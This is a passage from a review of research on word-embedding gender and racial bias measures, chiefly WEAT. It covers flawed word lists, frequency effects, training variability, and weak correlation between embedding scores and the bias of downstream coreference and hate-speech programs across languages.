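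Some published lists have obvious faults. A list of Black surnames and a list of white surnames both include Harris and Robinson. The unpleasant words from the 2017 tests include "divorce", "jail", "poverty" and "cancer", which may appear more often near one group in a text even if the writers don't dislike that group. Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well each method separates two lists, on a scale from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.93, but the Black and white surnames scored 0.05.

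van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated Antoniak and Mimno's work with their own code, since the original code was not public, and confirmed most of it. Antoniak and Mimno had found that two word lists with similar meanings are harder to separate in Wikipedia text. The same pattern appeared in the replication's *New York Times* articles, but it was nearly absent or slightly reversed in its book reviews. A word list that works in one body of text may therefore fail in another, even within English.

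Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where a word list came from, checking the frequency and part of speech of its words, comparing it with alternative lists for the same concept, and publishing it in full. Studies of many languages most often lack the comparison, because a researcher can choose among several English lists for women but may have only one translated list in a language such as Croatian. The spread among the lists that España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño gathered from volunteers shows how much variation a single list can miss.

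### Frequency in shuffled text

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested the effect of word frequency. They trained word2vec and GloVe on 1.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and scored about 220,000 words with the usual male and female word lists. Frequent words tended to lean male with both programs, and rare words leaned female with GloVe. To check whether this pattern came from English itself, they shuffled all the words in the corpus at random and trained again, five times. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but removes the patterns in which words appear together, so no stereotype can remain.

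With both programs, more frequent words still leaned more strongly male, and the effect was large from about 10,000 occurrences upwards. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the scores reflect the difference in frequency between the male and female attribute words, since male words are usually more common in large corpora. They expect the same distortion with other word lists and other kinds of bias whenever the attribute words differ in frequency.

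Word frequency can distort a WEAT score when one target set is more common than the other. If a language's science words are much more frequent than its arts words, science may look male for that reason alone. The size of this imbalance can vary between languages. Corpus size may matter as well. A word that occurs 100,000 times in 1.7 billion words would occur about 3,000 times in a Wikipedia of 50 million words, which might move it out of the frequency range where words lean strongly male. Valentini and colleagues did not vary the size of the corpus, so this is a guess.

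Their remedy is a measure that uses counts instead of vectors:

bias(w) = log(P(w | female words) / P(w | male words))

If "nurse" makes up 30 of every 100,000 words near female words and 10 of every 100,000 near male ones, its score is log 3, or 1.10. RIPA estimates the same quantity from vectors. In the shuffled text, the score did not clearly depend on frequency, but it skewed slightly male throughout.

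The count-based measure might have a further advantage in gendered languages, although Valentini and colleagues tested only English. Spanish *mesa* (table) and *mujer* (woman) get similar vectors partly because both follow *la*, but this shared article should have little effect on a measure based on how often the two words occur near each other. German pronouns could still distort the results, because *sie* can refer to physics as well as to a woman. The measure is also noisy for rare words, which have few direct co-occurrences to count. In a small corpus, a noun such as *física* may hardly ever appear near *mujer*. The measure also misses associations when a word appears near synonyms of *mujer* rather than *mujer* itself.

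Researchers who still use WEAT and have the training text can shuffle it, retrain the embeddings and run the test again. Any effect that remains comes from word frequency. This check would not reveal the influence of grammatical gender, because shuffling also destroys grammatical agreement.

### Training runs, programs and corpora

*Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) tested how much scores vary between training runs on the same text. Du, Fang and Nguyen trained 32 embeddings for each combination of two programs (word2vec and GloVe) and three English corpora, two from Reddit forums and one from Wikipedia. They then scored thousands of words against 23 pairs of gendered words such as "father" and "mother". For most words the scores were acceptably consistent from run to run. Consistency was poor for about 0.1 per cent of the full vocabulary and 0.01 per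 cent of the 10,000 most frequent English words.

Random variation is therefore a minor problem for common English words and a bigger one for rare ones. A language with little text has more rare words, so its scores will be less repeatable. Many multilingual studies also use ready-made embeddings, each from a single training run, so the variation can't be seen. Averaging several runs, as McCurdy and Serbetçi did, avoids this. Antoniak and Mimno instead trained on each of 20 random samples of the documents, a method that suits small corpora and also shows how far a result depends on a few particular texts.

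Du and colleagues also compared three ways of scoring a word: the difference in cosines, RIPA, and the proportion of male-leaning and female-leaning words among its 100 nearest neighbours. The scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92, but the methods agreed poorly in a stricter test of whether they respond alike when the gendered pair changes. The choice of program explained 43 per cent of the variation in that agreement, and the choice of corpus less than 3 per cent. XWEAT's English results also depended heavily on the program, so a comparison of languages should at least use the same program throughout.

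The corpus mattered more when they tested whether the words in a list behave alike. They took the eight-word lists for mathematics, science, arts, career and family from the 2017 tests and calculated Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when items rise and fall together. Most lists passed the conventional threshold of 0.7, but the mathematics list was consistent on a Reddit forum about science and inconsistent on one about history. Since the consistency of an English list can change between two Reddit forums, the consistency of its translations may well change between two countries' Wikipedias.

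None of these experiments varies only corpus size. The closest evidence comes from AraWEAT, where the smaller yearly corpora never gave a significant result on the mathematics test.

### Does a score predict how a program behaves?

Many researchers use WEAT to judge whether a language program is fair, or whether a correction has made it fairer. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 papers from leading conferences that had used WEAT or its sentence version since January 2020. They knew of no study that had checked whether a lower score means the finished program is less biased, so they ran one.

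They chose two tasks. In coreference resolution, a program works out which noun a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased program may fail to link "she" to the farmer. They measured how much better the program did on sentences that fit a stereotype than on sentences that reverse it. They tested coreference only in English, because Spanish nouns and adjectives mark gender so plainly that the program could find the answer from grammar. In hate speech detection, they compared the program's performance on tweets aimed at different groups, using precision (the share of flagged tweets that really are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful tweets that it flags). They used English tweets about men and women, and Spanish tweets about women and migrants.

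For each experiment, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word2vec and fastText vectors and raised or lowered their bias in two ways. They either removed sentences from the training text that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or that contradict it, or they moved chosen words closer together or further apart in the finished vectors. They then retrained the program with each version of the vectors and compared the program's bias with the vectors' WEAT score. They trained hundreds of models in all and report the results in scatterplots and descriptions, without a table of coefficients.

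- **English coreference:** a moderate positive correlation with word2vec and none with fastText.
- **English hate speech:** no overall relationship. Recall had a moderate positive correlation with WEAT when they altered the vectors and a moderate negative one when they altered the text.
- **Spanish hate speech against women:** no positive correlation in any condition, and a moderate negative one for precision with fastText.
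- **Spanish hate speech against migrants:** a positive correlation for recall with fastText, but only when they altered the text, and negative ones for precision with word2vec. They think the positive result is probably noise.

The Spanish results are weaker evidence than the English ones. The researchers used only one WEAT per kind of bias, and they found it harder to produce embeddings with an even spread of scores, partly because each Spanish word has more forms. The gender experiment altered how close male and female words lie to pleasant and unpleasant ones, but its published WEAT lists compare scientists with artists. To represent migrants, the researchers used names such as Brayan and Yamileth, chosen because people in an earlier study had judged them lower class. Names of any kind are also rare on Twitter.

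Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, also question the English results because of mismatch. A WEAT about mathematics and the arts measures a stereotype about school subjects, while the coreference sentences test stereotypes about jobs. They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings, more than twice as many as the original experiments used for each comparison, and ran WEAT with both the standard lists and words taken from the task. For coreference, these words were the stereotyped job titles and "he", "him", "she" and "her". The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT and the program's bias, across both embedding programs and all the performance measures.

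| Task | WEAT with the task's own words | WEAT with standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

WEAT predicts the bias of a coreference program very well when it uses the same words as the coreference test. With the standard word lists it does not predict that bias, and even the moderate correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found with word2vec disappears. Part of the strong result follows from the design, since Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings using an expanded version of the same job titles and pronouns that they then tested. The result shows that moving these words changes both the WEAT score and the program's behavior, but not that WEAT could rank embeddings whose bias differs for natural reasons, as a comparison between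 languages requires.

Even a matched WEAT did not work for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word alone does not make a tweet hate speech, so the program depends on more than the associations of single words. They also warn against replacing the coreference test with WEAT, because an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 still produced a program that did about 10 percentage points better on the stereotyped sentences.

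Coreference resolution, the one task with a strong link, is also hard to carry into other languages. In Spanish, grammatical gender reveals the answer. Turkish uses the single pronoun *o* for both "he" and "she", so there is no gendered pronoun to resolve. The coreference result may therefore apply mainly to languages like English, which mark gender on pronouns but on few nouns.

Work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure of bias inside language models that had correlated strongly with their behaviour. The correlation nearly vanished (r² = 0.025) when the measure was calculated on a different data set from the one used to test behaviour. The measure is not WEAT, but the same point about matching applies. The literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also concludes that an internal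 score can change without any change in behaviour.

### What researchers recommend instead

According to Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, anyone who wants to reduce bias in a program can either find a combination of word lists, embedding program and task for which WEAT predicts bias in the language concerned, or test the program itself. They think testing the program may be no more work than the search. They still consider WEAT a good way to describe bias in human texts. The correlations between WEAT scores and human attitudes across languages concern that descriptive use, so a null result for hate speech detectors does not count against them.

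Gamboa and colleagues reach a similar view in their survey of multilingual bias research. About 30 per cent of its 106 studies measure bias from internal vectors, and more than three quarters of those date from 2020 or later. Only eight studies measure how well a program performs for different groups. Gamboa and colleagues recommend moving beyond embedding methods to tests of current multilingual models, especially in the tasks people use them for. They also ask researchers to document how they adapted a test to the local culture, which was done explicitly for only 36 per cent of the test sets.

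Few languages have the labelled data needed to test programs for bias directly. A test of hate speech detection, for example, needs thousands of tweets that people have labelled as hateful or harmless and by the group they target. Gamboa and colleagues found fewer than ten bias tests of any kind for Bengali and Indonesian, and none for Hausa or Javanese. WEAT needs only word lists and a body of text, so in many languages it may be the only practical measure, even though nobody has shown that it predicts how programs in those languages behave.
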